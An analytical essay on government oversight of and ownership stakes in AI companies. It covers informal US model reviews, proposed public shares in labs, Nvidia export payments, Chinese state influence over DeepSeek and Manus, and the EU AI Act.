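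On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They said that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They defended such testing as a way to give defenders time, and did not announce a pause. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that they restricted access to the research, and AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* (2026) describes faster work on safeguards for their public and internal models. Three days later, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause and said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

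VandeHei claims more broadly that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He doesn't name the models, which may include Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. If there are others, it is hard to believe the White House's assurance in July that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

### The Super Intelligence Force

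In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force on AI policy. It is called the Super Intelligence Force because Trump had just ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump said the group would consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). VandeHei thinks the NSA's role in testing models almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton, who oversees the agency.

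The task force has 120 days, so it should finish around the start of February 2027. Curi describes two camps the task force will have to reconcile. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, have encouraged some oversight, including the voluntary reviews. Sacks and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, worry that regulation would slow development or shield the leading companies from competition.

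The group has made no public recommendations. Its co-chair Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, said in October that it might divide regulation among agencies. Kupor and other officials also like the idea of outside audits and direct reports to company boards. They think these would have consequences under securities law comparable to those of government oversight.

Some labs are asking for much more. On 30 November, Amodei suggested giving the government legal authority to block training or releases, and proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, reports that OpenAI's founders called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

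### Should the review stay informal?

Kupor argues that review should be informal because AI changes too quickly for fixed rules. A law based on what officials know now could soon be obsolete and have unintended effects. Informal review is also fast. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5's release, and OpenAI's delay lasted about two weeks. Informal review can also be discreet, which helped in the cryptography case, where the government and the labs kept dangerous findings secret for months while they prepared a public warning. VandeHei calls their handling of the case "smart, proactive thinking".

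The U.S. Senate letter of 3 August contains the fullest case on the other side. The senators accepted that the security concerns might be real, but asked which laws the administration was relying on, which officials made the decisions and how a company could present evidence or appeal. They also asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates an unacceptable risk, which was the point in dispute over Fable 5. Executive Order 14409 creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. A company can try to challenge a written directive, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon's, but it has much less to challenge when officials apply pressure by phone.

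The senators also feared that customers would turn to Chinese models if American ones could disappear without notice. They pointed out that the share price of one Chinese lab under US export restrictions roughly doubled after the suspension of Fable 5. One share price is weak evidence, but any business that had built Fable into its work lost access to it for 18 days.

Favouritism is harder to assess. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the August framework. Companies at the White House briefing on 4 August could read the final text but not photograph it, and companies that weren't invited didn't see it. Smaller and open-source labs told Nolan that they feared the rules would entrench the dominant companies' closed models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de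 facto licensing regime". Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

The administration appears to have treated the two leading labs unevenly in June. Anthropic, which was suing the Pentagon at the time, received a legal order with no details of the concern, while OpenAI received a request. One innocent explanation is that Fable 5 was already public and GPT-5.6 was not. But nobody outside the process can check whether this was the reason, and the administration could not easily prove it had been fair, even if it had.

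The arguments for flexibility are good reasons not to write a technical threshold into law, but much weaker reasons to oppose a law that names who decides, requires reasons and provides an appeal. Congress could leave the tests classified, let officials update them, and allow emergency suspensions with a prompt review afterwards. One proposal, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would put oversight in a civilian-led framework, where its co-sponsor Representative Lori Trahan argues people can see and question it. But VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models for dangerous abilities. This may underrate CAISI, but it is probably true of code-breaking. A civilian regulator would therefore still have to rely on the NSA for some of its evidence, though it could make the final decision itself.

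## The United States: government shares in AI and chip companies

The federal government also owns shares in some of the technology companies it regulates, including Intel, and has an agreement to receive part of Nvidia's revenue from China. It owns no shares in a frontier lab, though White House officials have discussed the idea with OpenAI.

### The Intel stake

In August 2025 the government took about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) cites the deal as a sign of the government's interest in such investments. The government received 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, when the market price was a little under $25. Little of this was new money. About $5.7 billion came from grants that Intel had won but not yet received under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law subsidising American chip factories, and the other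 $3.2 billion came from a programme for secure military chips. Trump said he had paid nothing for the shares.

The government's Intel shares came with almost no formal power. It has no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share, but can use it only if Intel's ownership of its manufacturing business falls below 51%. The warrant slightly discourages Intel from selling its factories by making a sale more costly for the other shareholders.

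Trump had more influence over Intel before the government owned shares in it. Two weeks before the share sale, he publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over investments in Chinese companies. Tan went to the White House, kept his job and agreed to the sale.

The government has also gained some control over a company without taking a share of its profits. In June 2025, it let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel in exchange for a single "golden share", which pays no dividend but lets the president veto some decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad.

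The government has extended the Intel method to other firms. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give $2.013 billion in grants to nine companies working on quantum computing, including IBM and GlobalFoundries, in return for shares. The GlobalFoundries stake is reportedly 1% (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). This method works on companies that want federal grants, but the leading AI labs raise their money privately, so the government has much less to offer them in return for shares.

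### Nvidia's payments for export licences

Nvidia agreed to pay the government for permission to sell certain chips in China, but gave it no shares. In April 2025 the administration began requiring a licence for exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier controls on sales to China. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips in China, and the administration let exports resume. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers, and that the government would take 25%.

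The payments had a doubtful legal basis. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the government from charging fees for licence applications. It is unclear whether the companies' agreement to pay overcomes these objections, but it makes a lawsuit unlikely, because the companies with the clearest grounds to sue also want the licences. Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that the government had not yet issued a regulation to put the 15% payment into effect.

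In January 2026 the administration tried a different approach by imposing a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200. Chips made in Taiwan enter the United States for testing before they go on to China, so the government can collect the tariff when they arrive. Chips for American data centres are exempt. This design is cleverer, but a court might still regard the tariff as, in effect, an export tax.

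The 15% deal can't have raised much at first. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15% of that is less than $8 million. Sales were low partly because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips.

The more important change is to the purpose of export controls. The United States originally restricted some chips on security grounds, because it judged them too useful to China's military and AI developers. The administration now defends the sales by arguing that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. That argument, if correct, would justify the sales without any payment, and a 25% charge does not make the chips safer if they are dangerous in Chinese hands. The charge does give officials who decide on licences a financial reason to approve them.

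### The proposals for the AI labs

On 5 June 2026 Trump told reporters that "pieces" of AI companies "could be given to the American public", which would become their partner. Deutscher cites a CNBC report that White House officials had been discussing the idea with Sam Altman for over a year. Under this idea, OpenAI would donate shares to the government, and an investment fund would pass the returns to households.

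On 2 July, NBC Palm Springs, citing the *Financial Times*, described a preliminary proposal for each leading American AI company to put 5% of its shares into a common government vehicle. The vehicle would be modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. It was unclear whether OpenAI's rivals supported the idea. Four days later, Trump said that AI companies would make "a contribution to the people of our country", but he declined to explain what form it would take (Chow, 2026, *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation*).

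No agreement seems to have followed. One obstacle is that a deal of this size would probably need an act of Congress. Trump ordered work on a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, in February 2025. But Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, points out that "no formal fund exists" and that an executive order cannot create one.

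Another obstacle was disagreement inside the administration. According to *'Make AI work for ordinary people'* (Munis, 2026), Commerce Secretary Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted to use the shares for Trump Accounts. Trump Accounts are savings accounts for children, and the government puts $1,000 into the account of each child born between 2025 and 2028.

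Something like Bessent's version has since begun through private gifts, which give the government no stake in any company. On 20 November he said that one of Anthropic's founders would make a large donation to the accounts (Reuters, *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says* (2026)). News came ten days later that Elon Musk and SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI lab xAI, would give two SpaceX shares to every active account (Revell, *Trump Accounts explained* (2026)).

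Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants the public to own a half share in AI companies. His bill, introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time tax on these companies, payable in stock. It covers companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI, and it counts data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as AI, as well as models. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to split them from its AI business. The two resulting companies could not share directors, own each other's stock or lend to each other.

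The stock would go into a fund run by seven commissioners, whom the president would nominate from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress. The commissioners would use their votes to block company decisions that hurt the public. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000.

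Altman told Sanders in a meeting that he agreed with public ownership but could not support 50%. The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, and according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

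### What 5% of OpenAI would be worth

OpenAI's latest funding round values the company at $1.25 trillion before the new money, and its finance chief has confirmed the figure, according to *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026). A 5% stake would therefore be worth $62.5 billion, up from $42.6 billion at the March valuation used in the July reports.

Suppose a fund earns 5% a year on its holdings and pays out all the earnings equally to about 340 million Americans. The OpenAI stake would earn $3.1 billion, or about $9 per person. The other rows below use Sanders's estimate that a 50% stake in the companies he would tax is worth $7 trillion, which puts their total value at $14 trillion.

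| Public stake | Value | Yearly income at 5% | Per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $62.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $9 |
| 5% of all the companies Sanders would tax | $700 billion | $35 billion | $103 |
| 50% of all those companies | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |

Even these sums depend on income that does not exist yet. Munis noted in June that OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable, and Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that OpenAI has more than $665 billion in chip and data centre commitments. OpenAI is unlikely to pay a dividend soon. A fund could raise cash by selling some shares each year, which works as long as the price keeps rising. Sanders's bill forbids its fund to sell shares, so if the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have nothing to distribute. Sanders conceded that "some people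 have some doubts" about the companies' financial success, but argued that the public could not lose money on stock it hadn't bought. The public would not lose a purchase price, but households that had come to rely on the cheques would still lose income if the payments stopped.

A 5% stake in OpenAI would carry at most 5% of the ordinary votes, and none if OpenAI donated non-voting shares. Even with ordinary votes, the government would have little say, because under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. By contrast, a holder of half the votes in an ordinary company can block anything that needs a majority. OpenAI's offer is therefore almost purely a way to share profits, while Sanders also wants control.

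### Would a shareholding government regulate less strictly?

The main objection to all these plans is the conflict of interest. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in The Wire China that a government with a stake in a lab may hesitate to act against it on safety or competition. She also worries that such labs could become "too big to fail". (China's national AI fund was reportedly negotiating a stake in the developer DeepSeek at the time, but she sees a different strategy there.) DeHaven makes a similar point about the government's neutrality, since it buys from these companies, taxes and investigates them, and can prosecute or subsidise them.

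A 5% stake in OpenAI would give the federal government little budgetary reason to avoid a safety order that hurt the company. If the order cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the stake would lose $6.25 billion, or about $18 per American. That is less than 0.1% of the roughly $7 trillion the government spends each year. The government also already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, which gives it a larger interest in OpenAI's profitability than a 5% stake would.

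But the tax applies to every company. If OpenAI loses customers to an equally profitable competitor, the Treasury collects the same amount, whereas a government that owned shares only in OpenAI would lose money. So a stake in one lab gives the government a reason to favour that lab, which the tax does not. Equal stakes in all the leading labs would mostly remove this problem, but the government would then have a reason to protect them from newcomers.

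The politics probably matter more than the budget. A president who has promised voters a share in the AI boom will not want to end it. A payment of $9 a year would create little pressure, but the $1,000 a year in Sanders's plan would create much more. If his commissioners slowed AI development and the companies lost a tenth of their value, the fund would lose $700 billion and the yearly payment would fall by about $100. The commissioners would have far more power than a 5% shareholder to stop a dangerous project, but they would have to explain the smaller payment to every household.

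There is little direct evidence on whether such conflicts change decisions about AI. The government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 in June 2026 while the two were discussing a stake, so the prospect of owning shares did not stop it, though it did not own any yet. The Nvidia case is more worrying, because the administration licensed a stronger chip and raised its own cut at the same time. That does not prove the money decided the matter, since the administration also had diplomatic and commercial reasons, and the sums were small.

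The conflict can also run the other way, because a lab that needs officials' goodwill to release its next model is not entirely free to refuse when those officials ask for shares. OpenAI's offer was evidently not a reaction to the June request, since the company had been discussing the idea for over a year, but a "donation" to one's regulator is still only partly voluntary.

A common reply is that the government could hold non-voting shares in a separate, independently managed fund. This would solve part of the problem. Officials could not use the stake to choose directors or push a company towards a political aim, and the people who review models would not be responsible for the fund's returns. The Intel stake meets only half of this standard. The government has mostly given up its freedom to vote, but the Commerce Department, which negotiated the deal, also issues export licences and awards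 chip grants.

But non-voting shares also lose value when a regulator intervenes, so the financial interest remains. The better remedy is for the fund to gradually sell its AI shares and buy a broad mix of investments, as Alaska's fund does with its oil money. It would soon have little money in any one lab. Sanders's ban on selling rules this out. The ban serves his aim of control, but it makes the conflict of interest permanent by keeping the fund tied to the AI industry.

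If the aim is only to share the profits, the government doesn't need to own stock. In a June essay quoted by Roll Call, Amodei suggested that taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a universal basic income. But such taxes raise little while companies make losses and investors hold on to their shares. Sanders prefers stock to a tax on profits because stock has value from the start.

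The government would find it harder to get this control without owning shares. Congress can only forbid what it has thought of, but commissioners with half the votes could object to a training run or a mass replacement of workers as soon as it came before the board. The commissioners would still need oversight themselves. Under the bill, the president nominates them and the Senate confirms them, much as they choose the heads of the agencies that regulate these companies now.

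## China: DeepSeek and the state

China's government owns a direct stake of less than half of one percent in DeepSeek, a leading AI lab in Hangzhou that became famous in January 2025 for its R1 model. Washington has only discussed taking a stake in a leading lab. The Chinese state influences DeepSeek much more through rules on launching models, buying chips and leaving the country than through its stake.

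### A lab without state money

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng set up in 2015. High-Flyer used AI to choose its investments, and according to Baptista's *High-Flyer, the AI quant fund behind China’s DeepSeek*, it built a portfolio of 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion). In 2023 it announced that it would pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human abilities, and Liang founded DeepSeek the same year. High-Flyer provided all of DeepSeek's funding. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which introduces a translated interview with Liang, says the lab had no plans to raise money and had promised to publish all its models.

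If anything, the government made this harder. Newsday reports that High-Flyer suffered losses when regulators cracked down on computerised trading. DeepSeek benefited indirectly from public spending, since Chinese universities trained many of its engineers. But officials did not set its goal or pay for its work, so China's best-known lab is not evidence that a state can build frontier AI from scratch. Official attention came later. In January 2025 Liang gave his opinions on government policy at a symposium. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* describes him sitting among grey-haired academics, officials and heads of state-owned conglomerates.

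Liang changed his mind about outside money in the spring of 2026, mainly because he was losing staff. 动察Beating's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026) cites the technical report on DeepSeek's V4 model, which marks ten of its nearly 300 authors as having left. Tencent had hired one core researcher, and ByteDance had reportedly hired another. DeepSeek's employees held share options, but without outside investors, nobody could say what they were worth. A funding round would put a price on the options and help pay for data centres that were becoming too expensive for High-Flyer alone.

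### The June round

DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in June. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that the largest investor was its founder, Liang, with around 20 billion yuan. The internet company Tencent put in 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. People had earlier speculated that the state's main chip fund would lead the round.

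Almost none of the outside investors own DeepSeek shares directly. They put their money into a partnership that holds the shares. A company that Liang controls manages the partnership and votes its shares. The investors get financial information and first refusal on later funding rounds, but they can't sell for five years.

The one exception was the state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which started in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan from the third phase of the government's chip fund. *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (陈, 2026) relays a report by *The Information*, whose sources said that the AI fund had invested 1 billion yuan directly in DeepSeek, could vote its shares and was exempt from the five-year rule.

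China's company registry supports most of this. *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (证券时报, 2026) gives the July entries, which list the fund as a direct shareholder with 0.28% and the investors' partnership with 8.52%. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) gives a payment of about 980 million yuan, which would buy 0.28% of a company worth 350 billion yuan, close to the valuations reported at the time. The registry entries do not establish the voting terms, so the claim about them still rests on *The Information*'s sources. It is plausible because shareholders in a Chinese limited company normally vote in proportion to their capital.

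With 0.28% of the votes, the fund can't decide anything. It may benefit more from direct shareholders' right to read board resolutions and financial accounts. A small stake can also carry special rights. In 2021 a state-linked company took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. Reports of the DeepSeek deal mention no such seat.

### The October round

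State investors played a much larger part in DeepSeek's second funding round, which raised 105.5 billion yuan and valued the company at 615.5 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* said they included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. According to 智东西's *DeepSeek千亿融资名单曝光* (2026), which relays the details, they supplied about 27% of the money, up from 2% in June.

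Readers can use the registry to check that figure. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists each investor's share of the new partnership. Tencent holds 9.5653% and reportedly paid 10 billion yuan, or about 1.05 billion per percentage point.

| State investor | Share of the partnership | Approximate investment (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 8.0 |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 8.0 |
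| Vehicle linked to China Life, an insurer | 4.78% | 5.0 |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 3.0 |
| Two vehicles linked to CICC, an investment bank | 1.91% | 2.0 |
| Fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC | 1.60% | 1.7 |
| National AI fund | Invested directly | 1.0 |
| **Total** | | **28.7** |

The total is 27% of the round, as reported. The national AI fund's second billion yuan also seems to appear in the registry. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 3.47 million yuan, and the partnership's 17.265% stake accounts for all but about 32,000 yuan of that increase. The remainder is a 0.16% stake in the company, worth about 1 billion yuan at the new valuation. If the fund received those shares, it now owns about 0.4% of DeepSeek.

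The other state investors got no votes and had little say over the terms. According to 杨, investors who asked for better conditions were told there was no room to negotiate, and one state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from joining such a structure. 动察Beating describes a state-backed fund that approached High-Flyer before the first round with 3 billion yuan to invest, was given an email address, and got no reply.

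IT之家 calculates in *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) that Liang still owns about 67.42% of DeepSeek. That is just above the two-thirds majority Chinese law requires to change a company's articles or merge it. His company also votes shares on behalf of the two partnerships, so he probably controls around nine-tenths of the votes.

The government may gain more influence from DeepSeek's need for money than from the shares. The company lost 715 million yuan on revenue of 475 million in the first seven months of 2026. The two rounds raised about $23 billion, enough for roughly seven months of Anthropic's compute spending at its recent rate. DeepSeek is now preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, and CITIC Securities, one of its new investors, is handling the listing. The stock exchange has to approve the listing and the securities regulator has to register it, so officials can delay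 DeepSeek's next large source of money however many votes Liang holds.

### Clearance to launch a model

A Chinese company needs official clearance before it offers a chatbot to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Provincial officials examine the application first and can test the model themselves. An app that only calls a model another provider has already filed goes through a simpler registration with the provincial office.

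The technical standard for the assessment requires the company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a second set that it ought to answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse all political questions.

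This gives the state a veto over public launches, which the American reviews do not formally provide. The veto mainly covers what models tell the Chinese public. The 2023 rules exempt research and any model that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they leave DeepSeek free to train what it likes. They also were not written to address the hacking risk that led Washington to restrict Fable 5.

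### Pressure to use Huawei's chips

Chinese officials want AI labs to use Chinese chips, especially Huawei's Ascend line, and have pressed for this mostly through informal guidance. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but technical problems persisted. The attempt delayed the model's release, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for running the model.

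DeepSeek has since moved closer to Huawei. It reportedly adapted V4, released in preview in April 2026, to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to 动察Beating, it also plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of the newer Ascend 950DT chips. Huawei could supply only about 16,000 at first, and it raised the price. DeepSeek still wants Nvidia chips too. According to 智东西, it doubled its fundraising target during the second round partly because Nvidia's best chips were getting more expensive.

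It is hard to say how much of DeepSeek's move towards Huawei is Beijing's doing. American export controls also push it that way by making Nvidia's chips scarce, and a sensible company would want a second supplier even if no official had asked. Official guidance can change which chips a lab tries to buy, but the lab will still be short of chips if its supplier delivers only a tenth of the order.

### State money in private funds

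Liang could do without state investors for three years because he owned a hedge fund, but most founders can't. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to figures from the data provider Zerone cited in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). Their share rose partly because foreign venture capital firms and private Chinese investors pulled back.

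The 90% is a share of the money promised to investment funds, so it does not mean the state owns 90% of China's start-ups. The money passes through national funds, local government investment vehicles (often called guidance funds), state-owned companies and privately managed funds. A founder who takes money from a private venture firm may therefore be taking state money indirectly. Even in DeepSeek's June round, 证券时报 (Securities Times) found that several large state banks had acquired indirect stakes through the National Green Development Fund.

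So much state money must make founders more attentive to official priorities. But it does not give Beijing central control over every company, because the investors want different things. A city government may care most about local jobs, an insurer about returns, and a telecoms company about having a model to sell to its customers.

### Permission to travel

China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, university researchers and employees of state-owned companies, and it now also restricts travel by people in private AI firms. The authorities reportedly began by requiring leading AI experts at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad. In September 2026, government agencies told some key people in AI and chips that their families needed approval too, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 정 (2026) in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*.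 Those affected include founders of major start-ups, and the spouses and children of some executives.

A separate set of rules from the State Council, China's cabinet, took effect on 15 September. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that the government can now stop citizens from leaving the country if they break the rules on importing and exporting technology, or if it considers them a danger to "industrial or technological security". People who engage in illegal activities abroad can face an exit ban of six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that the offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders will learn what the rules mean only from actual cases.

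DeepSeek lets anyone abroad download its models' weights, yet the people who trained those models need permission to travel. These controls have some logic, because the weights let others use a model, but much of the knowledge of how to train the next one, including what failed along the way, stays with the staff.

### The undoing of the Manus sale

Manus is an AI agent that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, such as researching a market and writing up the results. Its Chinese founders launched it in March 2025. It relied on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so it was never a frontier lab. Within months the company had moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut most of its jobs in China. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

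China's Commerce Ministry opened a review in January 2026 into whether the deal complied with the rules on technology exports and overseas investment. During the review, the authorities reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the companies to undo it.

Formally, an American company was buying a Singaporean one. China could intervene because Manus's founders had developed the technology in China and were still within its reach. Moving its headquarters had not taken Manus outside Beijing's control, and the government was prepared to break up an already announced deal to make that clear, even for a company well below the AI frontier.

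### Platform or command?

Angela Zhang, the law professor who warned about conflicts of interest in American shareholdings, and S. Alex Yang of the London Business School see these measures as parts of a system they call "platform state capitalism". Zhang writes in The Wire China that the Chinese government manages innovation much as a technology company manages a large digital platform. It first attracts firms with subsidies and other incentives, then regulates how they deal with one another, and finally imposes strict exit controls so that competitors can't take what the platform has built up.

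Zhang compares the national AI fund to Alibaba, which has invested in most of China's leading labs, sometimes paying partly in credits that tie the labs to its cloud service. On this view, the state is interested in DeepSeek as a way to build demand for Huawei's chips, not as its single national champion. DeepSeek's free models have users worldwide, and the better they run on Huawei's chips, the more reason developers have to buy those chips and write software for them.

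Chinese law gives some support to the simpler view that the Communist Party commands and companies obey. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation to support the state's intelligence work, and no court is likely to side with a company against the party on a question of national security. However, the Cairo Review calls one version of this view, Washington's assumption that Beijing could nationalise Chinese labs overnight, "partly true and mostly misleading".

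DeepSeek fits neither account neatly. Zhang's first step is missing, because DeepSeek joined the platform without any documented subsidy. The fund's investment came too late to explain the work with Huawei, because V4 was released two months before the June round closed. The investment might encourage more of this work, but a 0.4% stake gives the fund little influence in a company where one man has nearly all the votes. Zhang's account fits the second round better, when telecoms operators, chip companies and phone makers invested. Even then, DeepSeek screened the investors and wanted partners from industry, so a private company did much of the coordinating that Zhang attributes to the state.

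The same facts are hard to reconcile with the command view. A company that simply took orders would not leave a state-backed fund's 3 billion yuan offer unanswered, or go back to Nvidia after officials had steered it to Huawei. Defenders of the view can reply that these were minor matters and that Beijing would get its way on anything it cared about. The Manus case suggests they are right about Beijing getting its way. But in making this reply, they concede that the party leaves most decisions to others.

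The two accounts are closest on exit controls. Zhang's comparison with a commercial platform understates the state's power here, because Alibaba can make it expensive for a merchant to leave, but the state can take away a person's passport. The state gives orders about political content and when people, companies or technology are about to leave the country. DeepSeek has had a great deal of freedom to decide what to research, whom to hire and whose money to take, and officials have mostly had to use persuasion on those matters.

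### Work for the military

The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs have been deeply involved in the country's military-industrial complex, although one would expect them to work closely with the armed forces if the party simply commanded them. The Review contrasts the labs with Anthropic, which has placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China.

American officials, however, have accused DeepSeek and Zhipu, another leading Chinese lab, of helping China's military. In January 2025 the Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu, saying it was helping to modernise the military, which Zhipu denied. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence operations, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the armed forces and related bodies. The official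 did not publish the evidence. The Pentagon also lists DeepSeek's two largest outside investors, Tencent and CATL, as "Chinese military companies", a label both reject.

The procurement records are good evidence that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek's models, but weak evidence that DeepSeek helps it do so, because anyone can download the models and a defence contractor can install them without asking. A dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon is also very unlikely over a model DeepSeek has already published, since Liang has no contract in which to forbid a use and the army has little need to compel him.

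The lack of evidence for closer ties offers only limited reassurance, because much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's military work comes from lawsuits and a hostile press, and China has no equivalent of either. Still, the public record supports the conclusion that China's military benefits from private labs' work, though nobody has shown that the labs are part of its weapons programmes.

### The cost of keeping people in

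Exit controls fall mainly on people who have already succeeded. An unknown graduate can usually still take a job abroad, but the founder of an important start-up may need permission for a family holiday. So anyone who hopes to work overseas or sell a company to a foreign buyer has a reason to leave before becoming important. Manus moved after its product had taken off, which was too late. A founder with similar plans could avoid the problem by starting the company in Singapore or California and writing all its code outside China. Chinese researchers already abroad might return for a good job, but they will be more hesitant if they may not be able to leave again.

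Nobody has yet measured this effect. The family rule is only a few months old, and several things work against it. China's labs now offer interesting work and, since the DeepSeek rounds, very valuable share options. The steep fall in the number of AI researchers moving to the United States suggests that it has become less of an alternative. For now, the controls may well keep more talent in China than they drive away. But the people they drive away are likely to be unusually ambitious, and losing even a small number of them could hurt an industry built around a few exceptional founders.

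The controls also don't stop researchers from leaving for other Chinese companies, and the departures that hurt DeepSeek most were to Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi. Liang responded by enlarging the pool of share options, which was worth about 17.5 billion yuan on paper at the June price. The Cairo Review sees a more general danger, which it calls over-steering, in which supervision gradually becomes heavy enough to discourage the experiments that made the labs important.

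Beijing could reduce these drawbacks by stating which jobs require permission to travel and how long that requirement lasts after someone leaves. A young researcher could then take a post at DeepSeek knowing what restrictions came with it. The vagueness that Chong describes gives officials more discretion, but it also leaves people far outside the government's real concerns wondering whether the rules will one day apply to them.

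## Europe: general law, public computing centres and Mistral

The European Union deals with AI companies mainly through general laws, written in advance, that apply to every company selling in Europe. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its provisions apply in stages. The Act covers American labs with European customers, so the EU has legal power over frontier models even though no company based there builds one.

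### What the AI Act requires

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Since August 2025, the developer of a new model has had to keep technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties.

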